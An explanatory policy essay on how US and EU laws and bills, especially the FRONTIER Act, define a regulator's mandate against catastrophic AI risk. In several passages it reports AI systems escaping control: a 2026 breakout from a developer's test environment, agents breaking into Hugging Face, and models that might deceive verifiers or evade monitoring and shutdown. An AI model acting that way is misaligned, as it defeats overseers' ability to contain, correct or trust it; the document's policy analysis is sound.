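# Defining a regulator's mandate to reduce catastrophic risk from advanced AI

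## What a regulator's mandate contains

A regulator is a public body with legal authority over a private activity. It writes rules for that activity, checks whether people follow them, and penalizes those who do not. Its mandate is the legal text, usually a statute, that grants this authority and sets its limits. The regulator has no power beyond that text. For example, an agency whose statute covers only radiation cannot fine a power plant for noise. Legislators in the United States and Europe are now writing such texts for the companies that build the most advanced artificial intelligence (AI), to prevent mass-casualty disasters. Much of what an AI regulator can later do will depend on their wording.

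A mandate settles six things: which body is responsible, what harm it must prevent, which people and products the mandate covers, how much risk the public will tolerate, which events permit the body to act, and what powers it has and their limits. Newcomers tend to overlook the tolerated level of risk. A regulator could end plane crashes by grounding every plane, but nobody wants that, so legislators have to accept some risk. They can state how much, in a number or a phrase, or leave the decision to the regulator or the industry.

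A familiar example is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress created in 1974 and made responsible for the safety of civilian nuclear power. Its task is to prevent radiological harm to public health or national security from reactors and nuclear material. Its authority covers the companies that build and run commercial reactors, along with many users of radioactive material, while other departments handle nuclear weapons. The Atomic Energy Act defines the tolerated level of risk as "adequate protection" of the public, which the commission has spent decades turning into engineering requirements. The commission may act when a company applies for a license, an inspector finds a violation, or an operator reports an abnormal event, as operators must. It can refuse a license, levy fines and order a reactor to shut down. It does not decide whether a region needs the electricity or what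 households should pay for it, which are mostly matters for the states.

A weakness in any of these parts can make the others ineffective. A regulator whose mandate defines harm broadly but grants few powers can do little except publish reports. If the mandate grants strong powers but states no level of risk, the regulator will find each order hard to defend in court, because the company can fairly ask what standard it failed to meet.

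### Frontier models, evaluations and frameworks

Most of the new AI laws apply to frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their day. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators have mostly used training compute as a stand-in, meaning the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model. The US state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* counts both the original training run and later fine-tuning toward the total. It also requires that the model have general uses, so it would not cover a chess engine, however much compute was used to train it.

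Compute gives only a rough idea of what a model can do, so developers and outside testers also run model evaluations. They give the model tasks, such as finding a flaw in software or solving a laboratory problem relevant to making a pathogen, and score the results. The federal government's evaluator is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, which tests models before release by agreement with their developers. By June 2026 it had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington research institute CSIS.

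A frontier AI framework is a developer's written procedure for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk. It specifies which test results would be cause for alarm, which safeguards would then apply, who in the company decides, and how the company protects its model weights, the trained numbers a thief would need to copy the model. Under the Illinois act, the framework must also address the company's own use of its models, including the possibility that a model gets around the company's oversight.

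CSIS compared nine texts, among them six state bills, the European Union's code of practice and a proposal by Anthropic. All nine included a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation, but they differed on which models and harms to cover. CSIS attributes the agreement to the same few companies, experts and advocacy groups having worked on many of the texts. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that frameworks work than nine independent judgments would be.

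### Catastrophe, extinction, misuse and loss of control

Current US state laws mostly set the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. Existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Extinction would easily meet the legal threshold, but so would a cyberattack that did $1.5 billion of damage, from which the world would recover. The Illinois definition sets a minimum level of harm but no higher tier, so it covers extinction without a separate provision for it. Advocates often combine the two ideas. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) and allied groups (2026) told Senate leaders in September that advanced AI presents "substantial catastrophic and plausibly existential risks". The distinction matters when assessing a bill's powers, since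 a penalty scaled to a billion-dollar accident may be of no use against existential risk.

Either kind of disaster could result from misuse or loss of control. In misuse, a person directs a model toward a harmful end, for instance by getting expert help with a biological weapon. In loss of control, the model acts outside the limits its developer or user set, and they cannot readily stop it. A small-scale example occurred in July 2026, when an AI system broke out of its developer's test environment. Representative Houchin cited this event in support of federal legislation in a statement released by the Office of Congresswoman Trahan.

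Misuse of a model and harm caused by the model itself call for different remedies. To prevent misuse, a developer can screen customers, train the model to refuse dangerous requests and secure the weights. Screening customers doesn't help if a model causes trouble inside the developer's own network before it has any customers. A mandate whose powers began at public release would not cover that case. Illinois and New York therefore require large developers to send the state regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use.

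### Why legislators want a specific mandate

Product liability, consumer protection and criminal law already apply to AI companies. These laws mostly work after someone has been harmed, when a court establishes who caused the harm and makes them pay or sends them to prison. The prospect of paying gives companies a reason to take care, and for ordinary defects this works tolerably well. It works badly when the damage could exceed everything the company owns, which economists call being judgment-proof. A firm worth $10 billion loses the same $10 billion whether it causes $20 billion of damage or $500 billion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to guard against the larger disaster. Money also cannot compensate people who have died, and no court would be left to award it if humanity went extinct.

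Another reason is that much of the evidence about what a new model can do is held by the company that built it, and a court usually sees that evidence only after somebody has sued. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of how California should carry out its frontier AI law, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which rules made too early may entrench bad policy, while rules made too late may leave the public exposed. California responds by letting companies design their own safety practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and giving public bodies the means to check. Under this approach, a mandate is worth having even while the right safety standard is unknown, because it is a way to find out what that standard should be.

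ARI and its allies think disclosure is not enough. They want the government to set binding standards and require independent audits. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a common scale of AI hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards, modeled on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels used in laboratories. Federal agencies would publish the scale within six months. That deadline looks optimistic, because nobody yet has a measure of how dangerous a model is that is as settled as the one behind nuclear hazard categories, which depend largely on how much radioactive material an inspector can measure in a building.

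Opponents reply that existing laws and regulators suffice. A bank that uses AI still answers to bank supervisors and a drug company to the Food and Drug Administration, and a person who uses a model to break into a hospital's computers commits the same crime as before. Opponents also argue that a new regulator would add costs, slow useful products and write into law an understanding of the technology that might be out of date within a year. If a statute turns out to have a gap, legislators can amend it. The Trump administration has leaned towards this view. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for removing "red tape and onerous regulation", and an executive order that December created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. Londoño (2026) takes a milder position in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute.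 He favors light-touch legislation aimed at core concerns and points out that any bill could face a presidential veto.

The reply is stronger than advocates of new laws tend to admit, because some existing powers can be used before any harm occurs. According to CSIS, the federal government issued an export control directive on June 12, 2026, that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models. It didn't need an AI statute to do so. But export control is concerned with technology reaching foreign hands, so it let the government decide who could use the models, not whether their safeguards were good enough for anyone to use them. Sector regulators face a similar limit, because each can deal with a model only once someone brings it into that sector, which hasn't happened while the model is still inside its developer's data center. The argument for a specific mandate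 is therefore strongest for severe harm from a model that nobody has yet released.

### What is law and what is proposed

The state laws specify only some of the six parts. They name a responsible body, a harm and a class of developers. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, for example, makes a new office in the Department of Financial Services responsible, according to the New York State Senate's text of the amendment. None of the laws sets a tolerated level of risk. Instead, each large developer defines its own thresholds in its framework and must comply with that framework. The laws also do not provide for shutting a model down. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to be able to do so, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024, and CSIS found no such provision in the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York. Brookings'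 *What is California's AI safety law* describes California as choosing disclosure over restrictions on capability.

Of the three state laws, only California's SB 53 is in force, having taken effect on January 1, 2026, according to Center Forward (2026). New York's act, explained in Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), takes effect a year later, as does Illinois SB 315. The Illinois duties to publish a framework and undergo an audit do not begin until 2028, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The firm argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, since the leading developers operate in all of them. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed the Illinois bill (WGLT, 2026), blamed Congress for leaving the work to the states, the Daily Herald reported.

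In early June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) identifies as Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security. Developers may voluntarily submit frontier models for a 30-day federal review, according to Bloomberg Government's *America Needs One National Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

The most complete proposed mandate is in the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925. A bipartisan group of House members introduced the bill on July 23, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Under that version, as described in the Office of Congresswoman Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would oversee developers, whose duties would grow with their revenue and AI spending. The bill covers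 a harm similar to the one in the state laws. Safeguards would be acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk, but the bill sets no numerical threshold for this test. On a finding of imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model for a limited time, subject to court review. The bill would also preempt, or displace, state rules on the same subjects.

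Other federal proposals are less settled. A House Science Committee text of H.R. 9363 (2026) would establish an AI security center by statute. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a duty of care for AI companies with preemption. Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' office announced another plan in November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

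| Position in December 2026 | Measure | Dates | Main content |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | California SB 53 | Signed September 2025; in force since January 1, 2026 | Published frameworks, incident reports, whistleblower protection |
| In force | EU AI Act | In force since August 1, 2024; general-purpose model duties since August 2, 2025; fines on their developers possible since August 2, 2026 | Evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity for models at 10²⁵ operations or designated by the EU |
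| Enacted, not yet in force | New York RAISE Act | Signed December 19, 2025; amended March 27, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027 | Published frameworks, 72-hour incident reports, an office that can make rules |
| Enacted, not yet in force | Illinois SB 315 | Signed July 6, 2026; takes effect January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 | Published frameworks, 72-hour incident reports, yearly independent audits |
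| Voluntary | Federal executive order | Early June 2026 | 30-day government review of frontier models |
| Voluntary | CAISI agreements | Five developers by June 2026 | Testing before release |
| Pending bill | FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925 | Introduced July 23, 2026 | Tiered duties, emergency orders, preemption |
| Pending bill | H.R. 9363 | Committee text of June 22, 2026 | AI security center within the federal standards agency |
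| Draft | Senate negotiators' bill | Reported September 14, 2026 | Duty of care, power to block unsafe models, preemption |
| Outline | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer plan | Released November 19, 2026 | Broad AI safety legislation |

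## Which body holds the duty

Laws and bills assign the job of preventing an AI catastrophe to different bodies. The leading federal candidates are the FRONTIER Act's Under Secretary for AI Security and an enlarged CAISI, both inside the Commerce Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal chose the Energy Department in their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of September 2025. A year later, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which, according to the magazine Reason, would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. State agencies have duties under the California and New York laws. In Europe, the European Commission's AI Office oversees developers of general-purpose models.

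| Body | Legal duty | Who appoints its head | Binding rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under Secretary for AI Security (July FRONTIER Act) | Set minimum contents for frontier AI frameworks, receive incident reports, license private verifiers | Secretary of Commerce | Yes, on the subjects the bill lists |
| Enlarged CAISI (June draft, H.R. 9363) | Evaluate models and their security, write voluntary guidelines | Secretary of Commerce | None today; the June draft would have given its director most of the Under Secretary's later duties |
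| Energy Department (Hawley-Blumenthal) | Test advanced models before deployment, send Congress a plan for permanent oversight | President, with Senate consent | Can compel developers to take part in testing; Congress decides the permanent rules |
| Department of Artificial Intelligence (Sanders-Casar) | Oversee AI alongside a ban on superintelligence and a pause in advanced development | President, with Senate consent, as for any cabinet department | The statute itself contains the main prohibitions |
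| California Office of Emergency Services | Receive incident reports and risk summaries | Governor, with state Senate consent | Almost none |
| New York Department of Financial Services | Run the office that oversees large developers | Governor, with state Senate consent | Yes |
| EU AI Office | Supervise general-purpose models under the AI Act | European Commission | The Commission adopts them; the office prepares them |

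The Secretary of Commerce alone would appoint the Under Secretary. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, points out that the president appoints every other under secretary at Commerce and the Senate confirms them. The post traces the difference to the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft the sponsors released in June, which gave most of these duties to CAISI's director, whom the Secretary would appoint. The July bill dropped CAISI and gave the duties to an under secretary, but kept the method of appointment. The Constitution allows this for officers who work under a department head. Still, the Senate would never question the person writing the rules, and a Secretary who could appoint the Under Secretary alone could probably dismiss them alone too.

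CAISI's position is weaker still, because it exists by the department's decision and a Secretary could close it. The June draft would have fixed this by establishing the center in law, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Lori Trahan's office. The House Science Committee's H.R. 9363 would also establish it in law, and would give the Secretary three months to appoint a director with relevant experience.

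The Energy Department has national laboratories with their own supercomputers and staff cleared to handle weapons secrets. Those staff can judge whether a model's advice on building a nuclear device would work, which few people outside government can legally do. New York gave the job to its regulator of banks and insurers, an experienced supervisor. California chose the office that coordinates its response to fires and earthquakes, and left enforcement to the state attorney general. The EU AI Office can demand information from developers and evaluate their models, and the Commission can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

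### Promoting an industry and policing it

Nuclear power is the usual warning against having one body both promote and regulate an industry. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 required the US Atomic Energy Commission to encourage a private nuclear industry and also to license its reactors for safety. Promotion had a visible result whenever a utility ordered a reactor, but nobody could see the accidents that safety rules prevented, and each strict rule made the next order less likely. In 1961 the commission moved its regulatory staff out from under the general manager who ran the promotional side, but both groups still answered to the same five commissioners.

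Two episodes did particular damage to the Atomic Energy Commission's reputation. In the mid-1960s its experts updated a study of the worst possible reactor accident and found that, with the larger reactors then planned, one might kill 45,000 people. The commission did not publish the update, and the papers became public only in 1973. At hearings that began in 1972, researchers from the government's own laboratories testified that they doubted the commission's standards for emergency cooling systems, which are meant to keep a reactor core from melting if it loses its water. Congress abolished the commission in the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974. The new Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over licensing and safety, and a separate research agency took over reactor development and weapons.

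After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, a presidential commission found that some of the promotional philosophy from before the split still influenced the new regulator, which had inherited much of its staff. Critics have since made the opposite complaint, that an agency responsible only for safety has little reason to approve anything quickly, because it is blamed for accidents but gets no credit for the electricity that plants produce. In 2024 Congress told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit the benefits of nuclear energy.

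The Commerce Department faces a similar conflict, because its founding statute requires it to "foster, promote, and develop" American business. The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also want both safety and growth. In his office's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, Jay Obernolte promises both protection from catastrophic risk and that the United States will remain "the global leader in AI". The conflict is milder than the Atomic Energy Commission's, because the Commission helped design and pay for reactors, whereas Commerce does not develop frontier models. Commerce already regulates industry through its fisheries service, which sets catch limits, and its export control bureau, which fines companies. The difficulty would come in a hard case, because under the bill the Secretary, who also answers for the industry's growth, decides whether to suspend a model and need only consult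 the Under Secretary.

A standards body has a different weakness, which is that it depends on companies' goodwill. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, is not a regulator, so a developer that disliked CAISI's findings could decline to take part next time. In June 2025 the Secretary of Commerce removed the word "safety" from the center's name and also assigned it to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. The House Science Committee's *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026) would establish a center "to ensure continued United States leadership" in developing and evaluating AI. An evaluator with that purpose could still report unfavorable findings about an American model, but it would have a reason to do so quietly. A legal right of access to models would remove the dependence on goodwill, but the center would still be responsible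 for both evaluating American AI and promoting it.

Moving the duty to another body may not remove the conflict between promoting AI and regulating it. The Energy Department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's role of promoting nuclear energy, and it uses AI companies' models in its own research. The EU AI Office supports European AI research and adoption as well as enforcing the AI Act. A new department could have safety as its only purpose, but it would start with no staff or experience and take years to build.

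### Staff and money

Any of these bodies would need staff who can evaluate frontier models, and developers recruit from the same small pool at much higher pay. Congress allotted up to $10 million to CAISI's predecessor in 2024, and about the same to CAISI for 2026. In 2025 the center had a few dozen staff at most. The European Commission says the AI Office has more than 125 staff, though only one of the office's units specializes in the safety of the most advanced models. For comparison, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has roughly 2,800 employees and a budget of over $900 million, most of which it recovers in fees from the companies it regulates.

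The LessWrong critique *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the act would make the American shortage worse. It finds that the new office's only basis in the bill is one line in the definitions. No section establishes the office, authorizes a budget for it or gives it special power to hire. The June draft had authorized $100 million a year for CAISI for fiscal years 2027 to 2029 and let it pay technical experts above the normal government scale. The July bill lets the Under Secretary charge large developers a fee, but only enough to cover the cost of registering them. The office would have 180 days to write three sets of regulations, each with a period for public comment. The post notes that CAISI had just lost Chris Fall and Paul Christiano, and doubts that either body would work well soon.

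The missing $100 million authorization matters less than the missing power over pay. An authorization only permits spending, so Congress would still have had to appropriate the money. Under the ordinary pay scale, however, the office could not come close to matching a good offer from a developer, even with a generous budget. Sponsors can add both provisions in a later version, and according to the post, they will probably do something similar.

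### Private verifiers

The FRONTIER Act gives much of the hardest technical work to private firms called independent verification organizations, which would make a small office more workable. A verifier would judge whether a developer's safeguards meet the bill's test of benefits against catastrophic risk. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would need one. Companies in the tier below would need only a yearly audit of whether they follow their own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could still pass.

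The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require a firm that wants a license as a verifier to submit a plan to the Under Secretary. The plan would explain which tests the firm will use, how it will keep them up to date, how it will check that developers have fixed problems, and what qualifies its staff and subcontractors to do the work. The Under Secretary would have to find that every element of the plan is adequate and that the firm is independent of the AI industry. Verifiers would have to report their funding sources, but the bill leaves most of the detail on conflicts of interest to regulations.

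The developer would then choose a licensed verifier and give the verifier access to its records, staff and systems. At least every six months, the verifier would send a report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time. The developer would have 14 days to explain how it would correct any faults, and the verifier would then have seven days to give an opinion on whether the corrections are adequate. If new evidence overturned an earlier finding, the verifier would have to report that within seven days. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary within 72 hours.

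The bill sets penalties of up to $1 million a day for violating this procedure, for instance by refusing access or failing to respond to a report, but none for rejecting the verifier's advice. A developer could apparently respond that it plans no changes, publish a redacted copy of the report and owe no penalty. The Under Secretary's regulations must cover when corrective action is mandatory, so they might close this gap, but the bill doesn't specify how far they may go.

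A verifier would lose its license if its plan was misleading, if it seriously departed from the plan, if it lost its independence or if its methods became obsolete. It would also lose its license if a model it had verified proved not to be safe enough, unless it showed that it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make. This exception gives verifiers a strong incentive to put warnings in writing. It may also encourage them to warn about everything, which would make the serious warnings harder to find.

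Verifiers would get broad immunity from lawsuits. If a model they had assessed caused a catastrophe, nobody could sue them for property damage. Injured people and the families of the dead could sue only for willful misconduct, which they would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Following the rules would be a complete defense. The bill takes its definition of willful misconduct from the law that shields makers of vaccines and drugs in public health emergencies. Without some protection, few firms would take the work, since one disaster could cost more than they own. Because verifiers own so little relative to the damage, victims could not have recovered much from them even without the immunity. The public probably loses more by missing a trial that might have revealed what the verifier knew.

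The case for private verifiers rests on expertise and speed. They can pay market salaries for experts, and they can change a test when the models change, without the public rulemaking that often takes a federal agency more than a year. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, praised the bill's "strong auditing provisions" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. Competition could also help if verifiers tried different methods and the Under Secretary could compare the results.

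However, the developer would choose and pay the verifier. Credit-rating agencies worked on similar terms before 2008 and gave top ratings to mortgage securities that later collapsed. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, published in 2013, provides better evidence. Factories there hired their own pollution auditors, who often reported readings just under the legal limit. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change the arrangement for a random group of factories. The regulator assigned the auditors, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely pass a factory, and the factories then cut their pollution.

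The FRONTIER Act includes something like the repeated measurements, since the Under Secretary could order a new assessment to check an old one. It does not provide for assigned verifiers or a central fund. It forbids developers to make an ordinary auditor's pay depend on the result, but does not repeat that rule for verifiers. Checks may also work less well here than in Gujarat, where a second inspector could measure the same chimney, because two honest experts can disagree about whether a model's benefits outweigh its risks.

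The market for verifiers would also be small. Few companies spend $10 billion on AI, so a verifier might have only one or two clients and depend heavily on each. Many of the people qualified to do the work learned it at the developers, which makes independence from the industry hard to show. Under the bill, the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report on the market each year. The duty to hire a verifier would begin only a year after the Under Secretary had licensed one with room for clients. If no firm qualified, the duty would never begin, and the bill provides no government assessor to do the work instead.

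### What the courts will allow

US courts have become less willing to let agencies find large powers in vague statutes. The oldest limit is the nondelegation doctrine, which bars Congress from giving away its power to make law and requires it to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow. The Supreme Court has struck down federal statutes under this doctrine only in 1935, and it rejected another nondelegation challenge in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* in 2025. A mandate that sets a reasonable standard would probably survive such a challenge.

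The major questions doctrine is a greater danger to an AI regulator. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court held that an agency claiming a power of great economic and political importance must show clear authorization from Congress. A general duty to protect the public from AI would be a poor basis for stopping a training run worth billions of dollars. In *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended the forty-year practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, so judges now decide for themselves what the statute means.

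*Loper Bright* arose from a Commerce Department rule that raised a problem similar to that of paying verifiers. The department's fisheries service had required herring boats to pay for the observers who monitored their catch at sea. The statute allowed observers, but did not clearly provide for the boats' owners to pay them. An Under Secretary who tried to introduce the Gujarat system could face the same argument. The FRONTIER Act requires developers to retain a verifier and the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest, but a developer could argue, with some force, that neither provision authorizes a levy for a central fund. Adding a sentence to the bill that expressly authorizes the levy would settle the matter.

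Private verifiers raise a further constitutional question. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give some private companies the power to regulate others. A verifier that only gives advice is fairly safe from this challenge, so the bill's failure to make the advice binding also helps protect the bill in court. If Congress wants binding corrections, it would be safer for the Under Secretary to order them after reading the verifier's report.

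Precision also has drawbacks. Courts can easily enforce a compute threshold written into a statute, but the number may be wrong within a few years. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can avoid this by explicitly giving the agency discretion. Courts then check that the agency has stayed within its limits and reasoned sensibly. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary discretion to set its coverage thresholds at the level best calculated to cover the developers whose work presents catastrophic risk. However, the Under Secretary can raise the thresholds but not lower them, so if smaller models turned out to be dangerous, the regulator would have to wait for Congress to pass another law.

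Detailed drafting also leaves room for error. The July text defines a frontier developer by referring to "subsection (l)" of a section that has only numbered paragraphs. A judge would probably see what Congress meant, but a company facing penalties of $1 million a day would have good reason to argue otherwise. It seems wiser to set the purpose and the list of powers in the statute, and let the regulator tighten or loosen numbers and test methods under a stated criterion.

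### Federal rules and state rules

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act have changed their position on state law twice. Their June draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It also included federal duties on transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Opponents thought this was a bad trade. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

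The July bill narrowed the June draft's preemption to disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting, but set no end date for it. States kept their powers over child safety, privacy, consumer protection and their own purchases of AI. According to *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act "the best proposal (so far)"*, from Lori Trahan's office, the narrower preemption won over the consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft. Americans for Responsible Innovation was less supportive. Its *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* described the preemption as controversial and objected to the lack of a route for whistleblowers. The bill would in fact let any member of the public report an incident confidentially, but it would not protect an employee who did so from being fired.

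The July text is also unclear about which state laws it preempts. It forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on developers in the three subjects. The Office of Congresswoman Trahan names the California, New York and Illinois laws as the targets. Yet all three predate the bill's enactment, so a state could argue that their obligations are not new. The preemption clause has no delayed start, while large developers would have a year after enactment to publish a federal framework. If the sponsors' reading prevailed, California could not enforce its own requirement for much of that year, and the federal one would not yet apply.

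*Congress moves at tech pace*, another LessWrong post, calls it "a bold bet" to displace state laws when the federal replacement might not survive court review. Courts usually strike down only the unlawful part of a statute. They could therefore strike down a federal duty but leave the ban on state duties in place, and the July bill has no clause to prevent this.

Sponsors say a single federal standard would avoid a patchwork of state rules. So far the patchwork is modest, because the three state laws are so similar. Later laws are the stronger concern, since a company cannot easily train one model to satisfy fifty different safety regimes. States reply that they acted while Congress did not, and that they can correct mistakes sooner. Under the July bill, state attorneys general could still ask to receive reports and could sue developers for breaking the federal rules, though a federal suit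 over the same violation would take priority.

The November revision drops the July approach and makes the federal rules a minimum that states may exceed. State protections could continue while the new federal office hired staff and wrote its regulations, and a weak federal rule would do less harm. But developers would lose most of the uniformity they hoped to get from a federal law, since in practice they would have to meet the strictest state's requirements.

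Neither approach has come close to passing. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the FRONTIER Act as pending in the Energy and Commerce Committee. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*), which probably improves the chances of a federal minimum. The president would still have to sign it, and an administration that wants to challenge state laws in court has little reason to support a bill that leaves them in force.

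## The harm the law names

A regulator can act only against harm that fits the definition in its statute. The July version of the FRONTIER Act defines "catastrophic risk". The duties of developers and verifiers depend on that definition, and so does the Secretary of Commerce's power to suspend a model.

The July text from the U.S. House of Representatives has four requirements. The risk must be "foreseeable and material". The developer's handling of a frontier model must "materially contribute" to the harm. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. In that incident, the model must help with a weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or evade control.

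### The July definition, phrase by phrase

"Foreseeable" comes from accident law. A harm is foreseeable if a reasonable person in the developer's position would have anticipated it. This excludes freak events, but it may also exclude a model failing in a way nobody had thought to test for, which is what worries many AI researchers most. Test results make a risk easier to foresee, so a careless company also has a small reason not to test. The bill reduces that incentive by requiring large developers to assess their models.

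"Material" means large enough to matter to a decision, but the bill doesn't specify whether a risk is large because it is likely, because the harm would be severe, or both. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), a securities case, the Supreme Court held that whether an uncertain event is material depends on both its probability and its magnitude. If courts applied that test to the bill, a small chance of an enormous disaster could count as material.

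A model can "materially contribute" to a harm without being its main cause. A terrorist also needs a laboratory and money, but the model's help counts if it made a real difference. The contribution can come from the developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of the model, so the definition covers a model the company has not released and one stolen from a badly guarded server.

The floor for casualties is 51 people, counting both deaths and serious injuries, though the bill does not define "serious injury". The floor for property is roughly consistent with this, since the Department of Transportation valued each prevented death at $13.7 million in 2024, which puts 51 deaths at about $700 million. Property includes intangible property, so stolen money counts, but a fall in share prices does not. *AI #193* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported in November that billions of dollars had been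 stolen from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. A theft of that size would be large enough, but it would meet the rest of the definition only if it involved a frontier model in one of the listed ways. It is less clear whether lost business counts. The insurer Parametrix estimated that large American companies lost $5.4 billion when a faulty CrowdStrike update crashed computers around the world in July 2024, but a court might not count much of that because it came from interrupted work rather than ruined property.

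The Under Secretary could raise the bill's compute and revenue thresholds, partly to keep up with inflation, but could not change the $1 billion harm floor. At 3% inflation, $1 billion in twenty years will be worth about $550 million in today's money, so the definition would gradually cover smaller disasters.

The deaths or damage must also arise from "a single incident", another term the bill leaves undefined. In insurance, a lot of money can depend on such a phrase. Larry Silverstein, who held the lease on the World Trade Center in September 2001, was insured for about $3.5 billion per "occurrence" and argued that each plane strike was a separate occurrence. After years of litigation, the attack counted as one occurrence for some insurers and two for others, depending on the wording of their policies.

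The weapons clause covers chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber weapons, but not conventional bombs or guns. If a model helped someone plan a truck bombing that killed 100 people, the case would fall outside the definition, because the crime clause covers only what a model does without meaningful human oversight. The drafters may have left out such bombings because criminal law has long dealt with them.

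The crime clause lists cyberattacks, murder, assault, extortion and theft. Murder requires a state of mind, usually an intent to kill, and nobody has settled how a court would find one in a model. The bill treats the conduct as if a person had committed it, so a court would probably infer intent from the model's actions, as it often does with people.

Accidents are a larger gap. Suppose an AI system running a chemical plant misreads a sensor and releases gas that kills 200 people. A human operator who made the same mistake might be guilty of manslaughter, but not of murder or, ordinarily, assault. The system followed its instructions, so it did not evade anyone's control. The July definition would therefore not cover this disaster, even though the death toll is four times the required minimum.

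The control clause is the broadest, because a model can evade its developer or user without committing any crime. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that Representative Suhas Subramanyam sought new wording on containment after OpenAI's agents broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July 2026. That breakout killed nobody, but the definition concerns a risk rather than a completed harm, so a small breakout could still help show that a large one is foreseeable.

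An amendment published by the House Rules Committee (2026) goes further on control by also covering AI that interferes with the ability of auditors or government agencies to monitor it, contain it or shut it down. The difference would matter if a model deceived an outside verifier while doing what its developer wanted.

The July bill also excludes some harms, including harm from information that is already public and from lawful federal government activity. For example, a lawful military strike that a model planned would not count, no matter how many people it killed.

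### Other definitions in the United States and Europe

Most of the July wording comes from California's SB 53. The main differences are in the weapons clause, where California requires "expert-level assistance" and omits cyber weapons. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different definition. It set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries and included crimes of recklessness and gross negligence, so it might have covered the chemical plant. The amended act follows California instead.

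California's vetoed SB 1047 ended its list of harms with a catch-all for other grave harms of comparable severity. The newer US laws have no such clause. A closed list is easier to comply with, because a developer knows what to test for, and it gives a regulator less room to stretch its authority. But it requires legislators to think of every important danger in advance.

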